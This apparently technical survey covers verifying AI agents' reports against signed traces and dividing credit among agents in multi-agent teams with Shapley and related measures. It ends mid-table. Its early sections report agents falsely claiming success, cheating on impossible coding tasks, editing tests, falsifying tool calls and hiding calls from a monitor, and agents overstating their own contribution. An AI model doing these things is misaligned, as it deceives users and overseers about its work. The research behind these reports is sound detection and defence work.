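A cheaper approach is to give a model the whole transcript and ask whether the agent succeeded. Advani's study of false success tested this on customer-service agents, whose results a program could check against the final state of a database. In 616 of 1,730 failed runs (35.6%), the agent claimed success but the database showed otherwise. Another 753 ended with the agent admitting failure or handing over the task, and 361 were ambiguous. The share of failures with a false claim of success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned about why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

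False claims were even more common in AppWorld. The two agent designs that sometimes admitted failure still wrote "success" in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status (75.8%).

Five models then judged a sample of the customer-service runs under several sets of instructions. Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect judge would get 1. The best result was 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agents had not seen, did not improve on it.

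Confident closing messages seem to be part of the reason. Four of the five judges did better when Advani removed the agent's last message. The judges also usually rated honest failures as more suspicious than false successes, although the task had failed in both cases. The most direct evidence is a small experiment in which the last messages of honest failures were rewritten in a confident style, with nothing else changed. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed its verdict in 11 of 45 cases.

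Removing the prose does not solve the problem, however. In AppWorld, the judges saw only a list of the agent's calls to other programs, and the best AUROC was 0.54. They tended to treat a longer, more complex list as a sign of success, even if none of the calls had changed anything.

A simple classifier based on words and word pairs did better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on customer-service tasks left out of its training data. It took about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge. Its AUROC fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse.

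Advani also reports that by flagging 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of false successes and the best judge found 13%. This comparison puts the judge at a disadvantage. The published figures imply that about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test were false successes, compared with nearly half in the judge's test, so even a perfect judge could have found only about a fifth of them by flagging 10% of runs. AUROC does not depend on the share of false successes, so 0.83 against 0.64 is the safer comparison.

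The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 look for cheating by coding agents that had been given impossible tasks. It caught all 55 cases and wrongly flagged five of 202 honest runs, while fixed rules applied to the record caught 27 of the 55. Detection was easy, though, because the agents had to write a final report and disclosed the cheating in every case.

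An auditor can also misjudge a run by ignoring the agent's report. In a pilot study, Ghosh first labeled runs from the agents' actions alone, and nine looked like false claims of completion. In all nine, the agent had reported that it had changed a test.

FaithDetector's much better results may come from its newer model, or from asking about one claim at a time instead of the whole outcome. Nobody has tested FaithDetector on Advani's data. The judge in the file-copying experiment made the opposite mistake and rejected most of the successful work. A developer should therefore measure both kinds of error before relying on any judge.

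### What a trace cannot show

A trace can show that a file's text reached the model, but not that the model understood it. The work can also be wrong even when the report is well supported, because the tests it cites may miss the case that matters to the user. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026) recommends tying each claim to the operation that supports it and the period it covers, which would at least keep the claims within what the tests checked.

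Some actions may never enter the record. When an agent runs a script, the trace shows the command and whatever the script printed, but not necessarily every file it changed. Kim and colleagues note that the hooks they used to record Codex may not capture every tool. An auditor should therefore be more careful about concluding that an agent never did something than that it did. An action's absence from the record is safe evidence that it never happened only if the record covers every way the agent could have done it.

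Outsiders often have no trace to check. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 working systems for automated research and found published code for 83% of them, but published traces or random seeds needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. An auditor without a trace can still check some of the output. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) reopened the web addresses that agents had cited and caught 78.4% of the invented ones.

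### Who writes the record

Checking a report against the trace works only if the trace is genuine. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found falsified tool calls in some transcripts from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A false report can match a false transcript, so the record has to be written by something the agent cannot edit. A transcript on the agent's own machine doesn't qualify if the agent has permission to change the file.

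One solution is to have the software that runs the tools keep the record. In Basu's system, the model can only request a tool call. The surrounding software runs it and creates a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and short codes computed from the input and output. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees. If the agent then reports that a search found five emails but the receipt lists three, a program can flag the error. In a test with planted errors, the system caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and 87.6% of wrong counts, and added less than 15 milliseconds per response.

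The key and the recorder must also be out of the agent's reach. Ghosh ran each agent in a sealed environment, signed every tool call from outside it, and copied the agent's files only after the environment had shut down. In a scripted demonstration, one change to the transcript inside the environment hid two calls from a simple keyword checker, but both remained in the signed record. This shows that such tampering is possible, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 never altered its transcript in 40 runs where it had the chance.

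These designs still require trust in whoever operates the agent, which may be another company. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign the receipt instead. A booking site, for example, would confirm what the agent asked it to do, and the agent's owner could read the receipt without having to trust the operator. This could help with remote agents that reveal nothing about their inner workings, but only for actions that involve a participating service.

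A record can be intact without supporting the claim, so Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) test integrity and support separately in *Actions with Receipts*. Their receipts tie each claim to the exact source passage and the run that produced it, and exposed 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to swap in a different claim, source or run. But the basic version of their support check, which looks for shared words, accepted all 16 claims they wrote to fool it. In the refund example, a signature on step 15 would prove that 212 tests passed at that moment, but it would not support the agent's claim about the code it delivered.

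## Measuring each agent's share of the result

A trace can show that a search agent opened 40 pages and that a coding agent received its notes, but not whether the finished program would have been worse without those notes. To find out, researchers compare the full team's score with the scores of smaller or altered teams, then divide credit for the result among the agents. Each agent's share depends on how the researchers alter the team and how they divide the credit.

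### The score of a team

The calculations start from a value function *v*(*S*), which gives the score that a team *S* achieves. The score can be anything measurable, such as the share of programming tasks the team solves. *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines *v*(*S*) as an average over a set of tasks and over the random differences between runs. Because *v*(*S*) is an average, an agent with high credit may still have added nothing to a particular job.

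The choice of score can reverse the ranking of the agents. Lu and colleagues studied MDTeamGPT, a team of agents that imitates a medical consultation, by changing the model behind one agent at a time. The ranking of agents by their effect on diagnostic accuracy was almost the reverse of the ranking by their effect on answers about medical ethics. For example, changing the specialist's model slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06.

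Suppose a small team writes programs. A searcher looks up documentation, a coder writes the code, and a tester runs it. The value function is the share of tasks that each possible team solves:

| Team | Score |
| :- | -: |
| Any team without the coder | 0 |
| Coder alone | 0.5 |
| Searcher and coder | 0.7 |
| Coder and tester | 0.6 |
| All three | 0.8 |

### Leave-one-out credit and the Shapley value

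Leave-one-out credit is the full team's score minus the score without one agent:

LOO(*i*) = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* \ {*i*})

where *N* is the full team and *N* \ {*i*} is the team without agent *i*. The coder gets 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, the searcher 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the tester 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1.

These credits add up to 1.1, although the team scored 0.8. The searcher's notes add 0.2 to the score only if a coder uses them. That 0.2 disappears when either agent leaves, so leave-one-out credit counts it for both. It counts the tester's 0.1 twice for the same reason.

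The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this double counting. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time, and that each gets credit for the rise in the score when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

| Order of joining | Coder adds | Searcher adds | Tester adds |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Coder, searcher, tester | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
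| Coder, tester, searcher | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Searcher, coder, tester | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Searcher, tester, coder | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Tester, coder, searcher | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Tester, searcher, coder | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.65** | **0.10** | **0.05** |

The three values add up to 0.8. The coder's value is the 0.5 it achieves alone plus half of each joint gain. The other half goes to the agent that made the gain possible.

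The general formula is

Shapley(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every team *S* that does not include agent *i*. |*S*| is the number of agents in that team, and *n* is the number in the full team. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the agents in *S* come before agent *i*. The searcher adds 0.2 when only the coder has joined before it, which happens in 1/6 of the orders, and 0.2 when both other agents have, which happens in 1/3. It adds nothing otherwise, so its value is 0.2/6 + 0.2/3 = 0.10.

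The Shapley value is the only rule that meets these four conditions, known as the Shapley axioms:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the full team's score (less any score the task earns with no agents at all).
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every team get the same credit.
- Dummy: an agent that never changes the score gets nothing.
- Linearity: if the score is the sum of two parts, such as marks for code and marks for documentation, each agent's credit is the sum of its credits for the parts.

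Leave-one-out credit meets all of them except efficiency, as Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) note in *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems*.

The axioms make the Shapley value a reasonable way to divide a fixed total, such as a payment, but it isn't always the best guide to a decision. For a developer who wants to know how much worse the result would be without the tester, the relevant figure is the leave-one-out value of 0.1, not the Shapley value of 0.05. Because the Shapley value is an average, it can also hide how much an agent depends on its teammates. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024), which uses Shapley values to study how details of a prompt affect a model's choices, therefore also reports what each detail adds when it joins first and when it joins last. For the coder, these figures are 0.5 and 0.8. If the agents did not affect one another's work, both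 figures would equal the Shapley value.

The Banzhaf value is a close relative that gives equal weight to every team an agent could join:

Banzhaf(*i*) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

In this example, the Banzhaf value gives the same credits as the Shapley value because each joint gain involves only two agents. Banzhaf values don't always add up to the team's score.

### When two agents can replace each other

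If Cedar and Birch both find the flaw in file 73, the team can lose either one and still warn the user. The score is 1 if the user gets a warning and 0 otherwise, so both agents get zero leave-one-out credit. In half of the joining orders, Cedar arrives before Birch and raises the score from 0 to 1. Birch does so in the other half, so each agent's Shapley value is 0.5.

The problem gets worse with more copies. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives the example of three agents that each supply the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Each agent gets zero leave-one-out credit and a Shapley value of 14/3, or about 4.7. Each agent's Banzhaf value would be 3.5, which leaves 3.5 of the 14 points unassigned.

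A developer who removed every agent with zero leave-one-out credit would lose the whole result. Each zero is correct only for removing that agent alone, so the developer has to measure again after each removal. The Shapley value has the opposite weakness, because a developer can't tell from Birch's 0.5 that the current team would get the same result without Birch.

Lu and colleagues encountered this problem in one of their teams for office tasks, which had two identical agents for customer records and email. When the agents worked without an orchestrator, the leave-one-out and Shapley rankings of the agents correlated at only 0.10 to 0.50, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

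### What it means to remove an agent

*Agent That Matters* applies these measures to MetaGPT, a system whose agents imitate the staff of a software company, on two collections of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The product manager, which turns the request into requirements, was a "veto player", like the coder in the example above. The quality-assurance engineer, which tests the code, had a negligible or negative effect. Leave-one-out credit came close to the Shapley and Banzhaf values, which take more computation.

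The finding about the tester seems to conflict with *MetaGPT* (2023), the paper that introduced the system. It reported that adding other roles alongside the engineer consistently made the programs more likely to run and reduced the corrections people had to make. But the two papers used different tasks and scores, and a tester has less to contribute to a ten-line function than to a complete program.

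The score of zero after removing the product manager doesn't necessarily show that it wrote good requirements. In a fixed sequence of roles, the next agent may be unable to start without the product manager's document. Removing the product manager would then stop the process, and an empty template might have served nearly as well as the document it wrote.

"Removing" an agent can mean several things, and each version measures something different:

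| Change to the team | What the difference in score measures |
| :- | :- |
| Delete the agent's message and rerun the later steps | What the later agents lose by not reading it |
| Run the whole job without the role | The value of the role to a team that may adapt or break down |
| Keep the role but use a weaker model | How much the role depends on the better model |
| Replace one message with another from the same agent | Whether this message was better than the agent's usual ones |

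Lu and colleagues compared several of these on four benchmarks: Minecraft crafting puzzles, office tasks, research questions over a fixed set of documents, and competitive programming. Each team had four or five workers running on GPT-5.4. In some teams the workers worked separately, and in others they exchanged findings, reported to an orchestrator, or did both. The researchers measured credit on 100 tasks per benchmark, tested changes to the teams on 200 others, and ran every version three times.

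The orchestrator showed the clearest difference between removing an agent and replacing its model. Removing it had a Shapley value of −0.16 to −0.34, the largest loss for any agent in every team that had an orchestrator. Keeping it but replacing GPT-5.4 with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B changed success by only −0.04 to +0.03. The teams needed an orchestrator, but a cheaper model could do the job about as well. A developer who saw only the first result might spend money on a better orchestrator for no benefit.

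The programming team's coder had a large effect under both tests, partly because only the coder could edit the solution. Removing it lowered the score by more than 0.6 when there was no orchestrator. But when an automatic method rewrote each agent's instructions, the coder's new instructions added only 0.02 to 0.03, so its large effect doesn't mean it had the most room for improvement.

The best test is therefore to try the change the developer is considering. When Lu and colleagues had to choose one agent to receive new instructions, picking the one whose new instructions helped most in trials gave an average success rate of 48.0%, compared with 44.2% when they picked by Shapley value under removal.

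*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that deleting a message is a poor way to test its contribution. A coder that receives no plan is in a different situation from one that receives a bad plan, so the score from deletion measures the planner's presence instead of the quality of its plan. More reruns don't fix this. The paper's method, designed for training teams of agents, returns to the moment before the message, has the same agent write several alternatives, and lets the rest of the team finish the job from each one. The credit for a message is its average result minus the average result of the alternatives.

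This credit measures only how much better an agent's output was than the alternatives it could have produced. A planner that always writes excellent plans would get about zero credit for each one, even if the team could not work without a planner, because every alternative would be just as good. The method also requires a record of everything the later agents read, including tool results and stored memories. If a website has changed since the original run, the rerun starts from a different state and the comparison is no longer exact.

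### Asking a model to imagine the removal

Asking a model to predict what would have happened without an agent takes less compute than removing the agent. Lu and colleagues compared such predictions with the results of real removals. On the crafting puzzles, the model was wrong in 30% to 52% of individual cases, usually because it predicted success for a team that failed. GPT-5.4 did no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and neither detailed grading instructions nor asking the model to revise its answer consistently helped.

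The judges did better when the consequences were obvious. When agents worked separately on programming tasks, the judges mostly recognized that a team without a coder would solve nothing. But on research questions, also with agents working separately, they ranked the possible teams in close to the reverse of the real order, with correlations of −0.72 to −0.77.

*Agent That Matters* also found imagined removal unreliable, and reports that it used significantly more tokens (the units of text that models process) than real removal. Lu and colleagues found that it took far less computation. The implementations may explain the difference, since asking every agent to revise its answer takes more text than asking one judge for a prediction. Neither result supports using imagined removal where accuracy matters.

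### Why one comparison is not enough

Chen (2026), in *CausalOdyssey*, unintentionally tested how much scores vary by chance. The system uses four agents to suggest diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. Only one agent ranks the diagnoses, and the other three add comments afterward, so removing those three can't affect the ranking. Yet when Chen removed agents and reran the system on 1,122 patients, the share with the correct diagnosis ranked first changed by up to 2.4 percentage points. A researcher who didn't know how the system worked could have credited that change to agents with no influence on the score.

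Scores on some tests vary much more between runs. *ACED-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents gather and use evidence about causes, repeated its standard procedure unchanged, and GPT-6.1 Sol fixed 50%, 35% and 46% of the problems in three successive runs. Scores varied less on *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, where GPT-5.4 had a standard deviation of 1.21 points across repeated runs. Part of this variation came from the grading, as the scores still had a standard deviation of 0.95 points when a model judged the same finished runs three times.

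Leave-one-out credit is a difference between two uncertain scores. If each team's score has a standard deviation of σ between runs, and the researcher averages *k* runs of each team, the standard error of the credit is

σ × √(2/*k*)

With σ = 1.21 and one run of each team, this error is 1.7 points, so an agent that does nothing could easily appear to add or subtract a point or two. Reducing the error to half a point takes about 12 runs of each team. The three GPT-6.1 Sol runs have a standard deviation of nearly 8 points, so reducing the error even to 2 points would take about 30 runs of each team.

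Credit for a single message is noisier still. Chen, Sun and colleagues derive the variance of their estimate as σ²*n* / (*c*(*n* − 1)), where *n* is the number of alternative messages, *c* is the number of continuations the team runs from each message to the end of the job, and σ² is the variance of the result for a given message. With four messages, four continuations each, and a job that succeeds half the time, the standard error is 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Still, in a team of two agents, message rankings based on four continuations had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16. Two such references had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other.

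These error sizes matter for Lu and colleagues' results because half of their removal effects were smaller than about 2.6 points and half of their model-replacement effects were smaller than 1.2 points. When they repeated real removals on the crafting puzzles, the two rankings of the possible teams correlated at 0.76 to 0.86. The finding that removing an orchestrator or a coder causes large losses is reliable, but the ranking of the minor agents often isn't.

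The Banzhaf value may be less sensitive to noise than the Shapley value. *Data Banzhaf* (2022), a study of training examples' contributions to a model, found that Banzhaf rankings stayed fairly stable when the measured scores varied at random (an average correlation of 0.86), while Shapley rankings became almost meaningless (0.04). It's unclear how much of this advantage would carry over from training examples to small teams of agents.

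### The cost of exact Shapley values

An exact Shapley value can require the score of every possible team. Each agent is either in or out, so *n* agents can form 2ⁿ teams, including the empty one. The order in which agents join adds no runs, because the formula uses only each team's score. Leave-one-out credit needs only *n* + 1 scores.

With six agents, 100 tasks and three runs of each, exact Shapley values require 19,200 jobs and leave-one-out credit requires 2,100. The 300 sub-agents that Moonshot reports for Kimi K2.6 could form about 2 × 10⁹⁰ different teams. A researcher can reduce the number of jobs by skipping teams that obviously cannot work, or by averaging over a random sample of the orders in which agents could join the team, but sampling adds error to the variation between runs.

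Lu and colleagues published what their measurements cost. These figures cover one round of each measurement, added up over the four ways of organizing the team, and the researchers ran three rounds:

| Benchmark | Leave-one-out, real removals | Shapley, real removals | Shapley, removals imagined by a judge |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Crafting puzzles | $213 | $705 | $27 |
| Office tasks | $44 | $145 | $15 |
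| Research questions | $1,857 | $4,165 | $22 |
| Programming | $625 | $1,354 | $23 |

Leave-one-out credit reduced computation by a factor of two to three. This reduction was smaller than the number of teams would suggest, presumably because small teams use less text and some teams can't run at all.

Leave-one-out takes less computation than Shapley values and often led to the same decisions. Across the four benchmarks, the two measures' rankings under removal had an average correlation of 0.82. Lu and colleagues then used each ranking to decide which agents to remove, replace or improve first. Average success was only 0.004 lower with leave-one-out, when typical success was 0.38. Some of the agreement comes from easy cases, since both measures quickly identify an indispensable coder or orchestrator. When the researchers kept that agent in every team, the correlation for the other agents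 fell by 0.11 on average.

The two measures can still lead to different conclusions about how useful a team's agents are. Removing an agent was harmful in 91% of cases as measured by Shapley value. Yet removing the agent with the lowest leave-one-out credit from the full team left success unchanged or improved it in 12 of 16 settings. In the office tasks, success rose by 3.5 points on average and token use fell by 26.5%. Many agents that would help a small team apparently add little once the others are present.

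Calculating exact credit takes much less computation when the score comes from a formula instead of the outcome of a job. Tang, Mei and colleagues used a version of the Shapley approach for very large groups to divide measures of activity on the social network Bluesky among 1.67 million users. This was possible because they calculated each measure directly from the users' followers, posts and replies. Nobody has such a formula for how a coding team would perform without its searcher.

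### Credit from a single trace

Jiang and colleagues propose a way to calculate Shapley-style credit from one finished run. This would also work for jobs that nobody can repeat. Their approach, semantic cooperative games, follows the ideas in the final answer back to the agents that introduced or changed them:

1. A grader lists the points in the answer that earn marks, and how many marks each is worth.
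2. A language model traces each point back through the agents' messages. It labels every statement along the way as new, preserved from an earlier statement, or derived from earlier ones.
3. Each step from one statement to the next belongs to the agent that made it.
4. A program works out which sets of agents were sufficient to produce each point and removes redundant sets. If Birch alone is sufficient, for example, it drops the set "Ash and Birch".
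5. The program treats these conditions as a value function and calculates Shapley values from it, without running any smaller teams.

In one example, agent A extracts a patient's symptoms and weight from a medical record. Agent B uses them to diagnose a heart attack and work out that the patient needs a lower dose of a drug. Agent C reaches the same diagnosis directly from the record, and agent D writes the prescription. The diagnosis earns 10 marks and the prescription 20.

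Either A and B together or C alone could supply the diagnosis. These three agents can join in six different orders. C completes the diagnosis in four of them, and A and B in one each, so C gets 6.7 marks and A and B get 1.7 each. The prescription requires A, B and D, which get 6.7 marks each. C gets nothing for the prescription, because A and B are already needed to work out the dose and can supply the diagnosis without C. In total, A and B get 8.3 marks each, and C and D get 6.7 each.

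Jiang and colleagues prove that their credit equals the ordinary Shapley value if the score depends only on which agents take part, the trace shows everything relevant, and no agent's work hides another's or depends on the order in which the agents act. To test the method under these conditions, they had three agents answer separate parts of 50 medical questions and graded every combination of the answers.

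| Method | Agreement with the exact Shapley ranking | Average error in marks | Model calls per question |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Exact Shapley value | 1 | 0 | 95.9 |
| Leave-one-out credit | 0.575 | 15.08 | 54.8 |
| A model estimates the shares directly | 0.479 | 12.90 | 13.7 |
| Semantic cooperative game | 0.814 | 6.61 | 13.7 |

The errors are totals over the three agents. The trace-based method did best among the methods that need little computation, but it sometimes missed an alternative source. In one case, two agents recognized a skin infection, but the method credited only the first because the second had stated it as a firm diagnosis instead of a possibility.

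The comparison also leaves out some of the difficulty, because the researchers excluded grading points with inconsistent verdicts from the main test. When the grader judged the same text three times, its verdicts differed for at least one combination of agents on 22% of the grading points in a sample.

### Influence or reuse of text

The semantic method credits an agent when its material appears in the answer, but reused material doesn't always affect the result. For example, the coder might have written the same program without the searcher's notes, or another agent might have supplied the same fact.

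Jiang and colleagues tested whether the links they found between statements reflected more than similar wording. For each of 160 links from earlier statements to a later one, they deleted every mention of the earlier statements and had the same agent write its message again. As a control, they reworded the text without deleting any of its claims. The later statement appeared in 96% of the runs with the original text, 96% with the reworded text and 2% after the deletion. By their criteria, 149 of the 160 links passed.

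So most of the links reflect real influence on the next message. But the test held everything else fixed and checked only that message, not the final score. It also deleted every mention of the information, including repetitions, which shows that the receiving agent needed the information but not that it needed the particular agent that supplied it. The researchers tested only links that the model had found, so the results provide little evidence about influences it missed.

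A second experiment looked at the final score. It used four kinds of five-agent teams, with 50 jobs each, and compared each agent's semantic credit with the damage from removing it or feeding false statements into its work. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 for removal and 0.87 for moderate or strong false statements. The researchers had given these teams clearly separate duties and kept later agents from reconstructing missing information, which probably helped. Even so, the medical-safety team shows how far the measures can diverge:

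| Agent's task | Share of semantic credit | Share of losses from removal | Share of losses from strong false statements |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Extract the facts of the case | 39% | 15% | 33% |
| Set the format and limits of remote advice | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Assess the risk | 38% | 5% | 35% |
| Recommend the next step | 22% | 78% | 32% |
| Pass the answer on unchanged | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agent that assessed the risk supplied much of the material in the answer, but removing it did little harm, probably because other agents could make up for its absence. The agent that recommended the next step was much harder to replace than its semantic credit suggests. If contribution means the difference an agent made, the removal figures measure it more closely.

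The losses from false statements should also be interpreted cautiously because an agent that can spoil a result has not necessarily improved it. In a separate test, a final agent only merged and formatted the others' work. It earned little semantic credit, but corrupting it could ruin the whole answer, so it is still important to protect.

The results also depend on which model reads the trace. Agent rankings from four alternative models correlated with the original model's at 0.82 to 0.96, but the individual links they found often differed. For two of the four, only about 6% of the links that either model found were common to both. The agent rankings are therefore more reliable than the detailed explanation of where an idea came from.

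An agent can influence the result without contributing a statement to the answer, which leaves nothing to trace. A tester that finds no bugs may convince the orchestrator to stop, and a failed search may save the coder from a bad approach. A trace also can't show how the team would have adapted to an agent's absence. If Cedar and Birch both report the flaw in file 73 and the orchestrator quotes only Cedar, a semantic analysis could reasonably give Cedar all the credit, even though Birch's report would have been enough on its own.

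## Letting agents rate their own and each other's contributions

An orchestrator could ask each sub-agent what share of the credit it deserves, instead of rerunning a job many times to measure contributions. People asked this usually give themselves too much credit. In the closest comparison so far, a language model was less biased than people, but only one model was tested. Researchers have also used agents' ratings in training and let agents bargain over shares, but they have not shown that the ratings match the contributions they would measure by removing an agent.

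### How people divide credit

Lepper, Mueller-Gastell and Wang (2023), in *(Over)claiming Credit in Collaborations*, had online workers solve riddles by text chat in teams of three. Afterward, each member privately divided 100% of the credit among the three, with the chat transcript on screen. Outside raters read the same chats and divided the credit too. Members earned more if their answers were close to the raters', so they had a reason to be accurate.

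The 291 members claimed 51% for themselves on average, while the raters gave them 33%. The claims could not all be right, because three shares of 51% add up to 153%. General overconfidence doesn't seem to explain the bias, because members who overestimated their scores on a science quiz claimed no more credit than the others.

Lepper and colleagues then changed how they asked for the claims:

| How members made their claims | Average claim | Average from raters | Difference in points |
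| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Privately, right after the task | 51.0% | 32.8% | 18.2 |
| Privately, three days later | 54.0% | 35.2% | 18.8 |
| Visible to teammates, usually after a discussion | 43.3% | 30.6% | 12.7 |

Waiting made little difference, but openness helped. A second task, in which teams solved short sums, suggests that discussing the claims mattered more than making them public. The researchers knew exactly how many correct answers each person had submitted in this task. When teammates could see the claims but had not discussed them, 43% of members ranked themselves too high within the team, compared with 24% when there was a discussion. Only 51 people took part without a discussion, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

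Thinking about teammates first can also reduce overclaiming. UCLA Anderson Review's *Collaboration's Downside* describes a survey of nearly 200 authors from 145 journal articles, each written by three to six people. Some authors had to list their co-authors and estimate each one's contribution before their own. They still claimed too much on average, but less than authors who considered only themselves. As a side effect, among the authors who did this exercise, those who believed they had contributed a lot were less willing to work with the same people again (4.67 on a seven-point scale) than those who claimed less (5.53).

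Larger teams make the problem worse. In another experiment the magazine describes, museum visitors squeezed hand grips in teams and each estimated their share of the team's total. The estimates added up to 104% in teams of three and 114% in teams of six.

One explanation for why people overestimate their share of joint work is that they know much more about their own work than about anyone else's. Vanity can't fully explain it, since a 1979 study found that spouses also claimed too much responsibility for starting arguments. A sub-agent has even less information than a human teammate because it usually sees none of the other agents' work. An orchestrator could show it the other agents' reports before asking it to estimate its share, but if those reports are false, the estimate will be wrong too.

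The orchestrator would also have to define "share". Accurate leave-one-out credits can add up to more than 100%, so a total above 100% is evidence of inflation only if the agents knew they were dividing a fixed amount.

### Whether language models inflate their share

Few studies test this question directly. The closest, *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), gave agents a game that 764 people had already played. Two players each choose one of nine places to gather food, and places with more food have a higher risk of a predator attack. The pair goes to the midpoint of the two choices and shares the reward or loss equally. Each player then divides the credit for a success, or the blame for an attack, between itself and its partner.

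The 800 agents all ran on Llama-3.3-70B, with instructions that made them cautious, neutral or bold. These are the average shares that players assigned to themselves when the two had chosen different places:

| | People | Agents |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Credit claimed by the player who took more risk | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Credit claimed by the player who took less risk | 46.9% | 43.4% |
| **Total credit claimed** | **112.5%** | **109.0%** |
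| Blame accepted by the player who took more risk | 61.9% | 56.8% |
| Blame accepted by the player who took less risk | 30.0% | 43.0% |
| **Total blame accepted** | **91.9%** | **99.8%** |

Both groups claimed too much credit, though the agents claimed slightly less than the people. They differed more on blame. People left about 8% of it unclaimed, mostly because the cautious partner accepted so little, while the agents accepted almost exactly the right total. Across all trials, the credit people claimed for successes exceeded the blame they accepted for failures by 8.1 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for agents.

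The agents may not have been judging carefully, though. They chose an even split in 74% of trials, and an agent that always answers "half" shows no bias even if its partner did all the work. They also had nothing to gain from claiming a larger share. In Xu and colleagues' tests, deceptive reports became far more common once agents had an incentive to misreport. Agents might likewise overstate their contributions if their ratings affected their rewards or next assignments.

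Okada and colleagues also found that people who gave more weight to their partner's preferences when choosing a place were less biased toward themselves when dividing credit. This link was weaker among the agents, and it disappeared after the researchers accounted for how far apart the partners' choices were. The researchers therefore warn against using such self-reports to predict how a group of agents will behave.

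### Two ways to reward a pair of agents

Training must turn one result into a reward for each agent. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared measured credit with credit based on the agents' own ratings. In each two-agent team, a "Thinker" wrote out some reasoning about a mathematics problem, and a "Solver" read it and gave the answer.

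The simplest method gives both agents the same reward, so a Thinker whose notes were useless gets as much as the Solver that ignored them. Li and colleagues' first alternative, CCPO, gives the Thinker its leave-one-out credit, *R*(both agents) − *R*(Solver alone), where *R* is the reward for the answer. The Solver attempts the same problem without the Thinker's notes to supply the second term. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the Thinker gets 1 when the Solver succeeds only with the notes, 0 when the notes make no difference, and −1 when the Solver succeeds only without them. The training program then rescales these credits.

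The same subtraction doesn't work for the Solver, because there is no answer without the Solver. The Solver's reward combines the team's result with the Solver's result when working alone. The team's result counts for more if the Thinker has been helpful in the past.

The second alternative, SEPO, avoids the extra attempts. Each agent rates itself and its partner on a fixed scale, and a program combines the ratings:

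score = η × self-rating + (1 − η) × partner's rating

weight = own score / (own score + partner's score)

bonus = weight − average weight over several attempts at the same problem

Here η sets how much self-ratings count. An outside check of the final answer then decides most of the reward:

- If the answer is right: reward = 1 + 0.2 × bonus
- If the answer is wrong: reward = −1 − 0.2 × bonus

A high weight therefore raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one. Since a bonus always lies between −1 and 1, the ratings can never change the reward by more than 0.2 or give a wrong answer a higher reward than a right one.

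### When one agent rates itself too highly

Suppose that ratings run from 0 to 10 and that self-ratings and partners' ratings count equally. The Thinker deserves a 4 and the Solver a 6, and the Solver rates both correctly. The Thinker rates the Solver correctly but may exaggerate its own work:

| | Thinker rates itself honestly | Thinker exaggerates |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Thinker's self-rating | 4 | 10 |
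| Solver's rating of the Thinker | 4 | 4 |
| Thinker's score | 4 | 7 |
| Solver's score | 6 | 6 |
| Thinker's weight | 0.40 | 0.54 |

If the Thinker exaggerates in one of four attempts, its average weight is 0.43, so its bonus in that attempt is about 0.10. It then receives 1.02 instead of 1 for a right answer, and −1.02 instead of −1 for a wrong one. If it exaggerates equally in all four attempts, its weight equals the average in each, so it gains nothing.

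The limit of 0.2 may offer less protection than it seems to. Training methods of this kind usually compare attempts at the same problem by subtracting their average reward and dividing by their spread. If all four answers are right, the 1 that they share cancels out, leaving only the bonuses, which the division magnifies. In the example, the exaggerated attempt would look clearly better than the three honest ones, which could teach the Thinker to exaggerate. If all four answers are wrong, the same calculation discourages exaggeration, so a team that usually succeeds would get more encouragement to exaggerate than discouragement. Li and colleagues do not report whether the self-ratings rose during training.

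### What the training achieved

These are the percentages of problems that two teams solved after training with each kind of reward. Both agents in a team ran on the same model.

| Test | Qwen2.5-1.5B: shared | CCPO | SEPO | OLMo3-7B: shared | CCPO | SEPO |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: |
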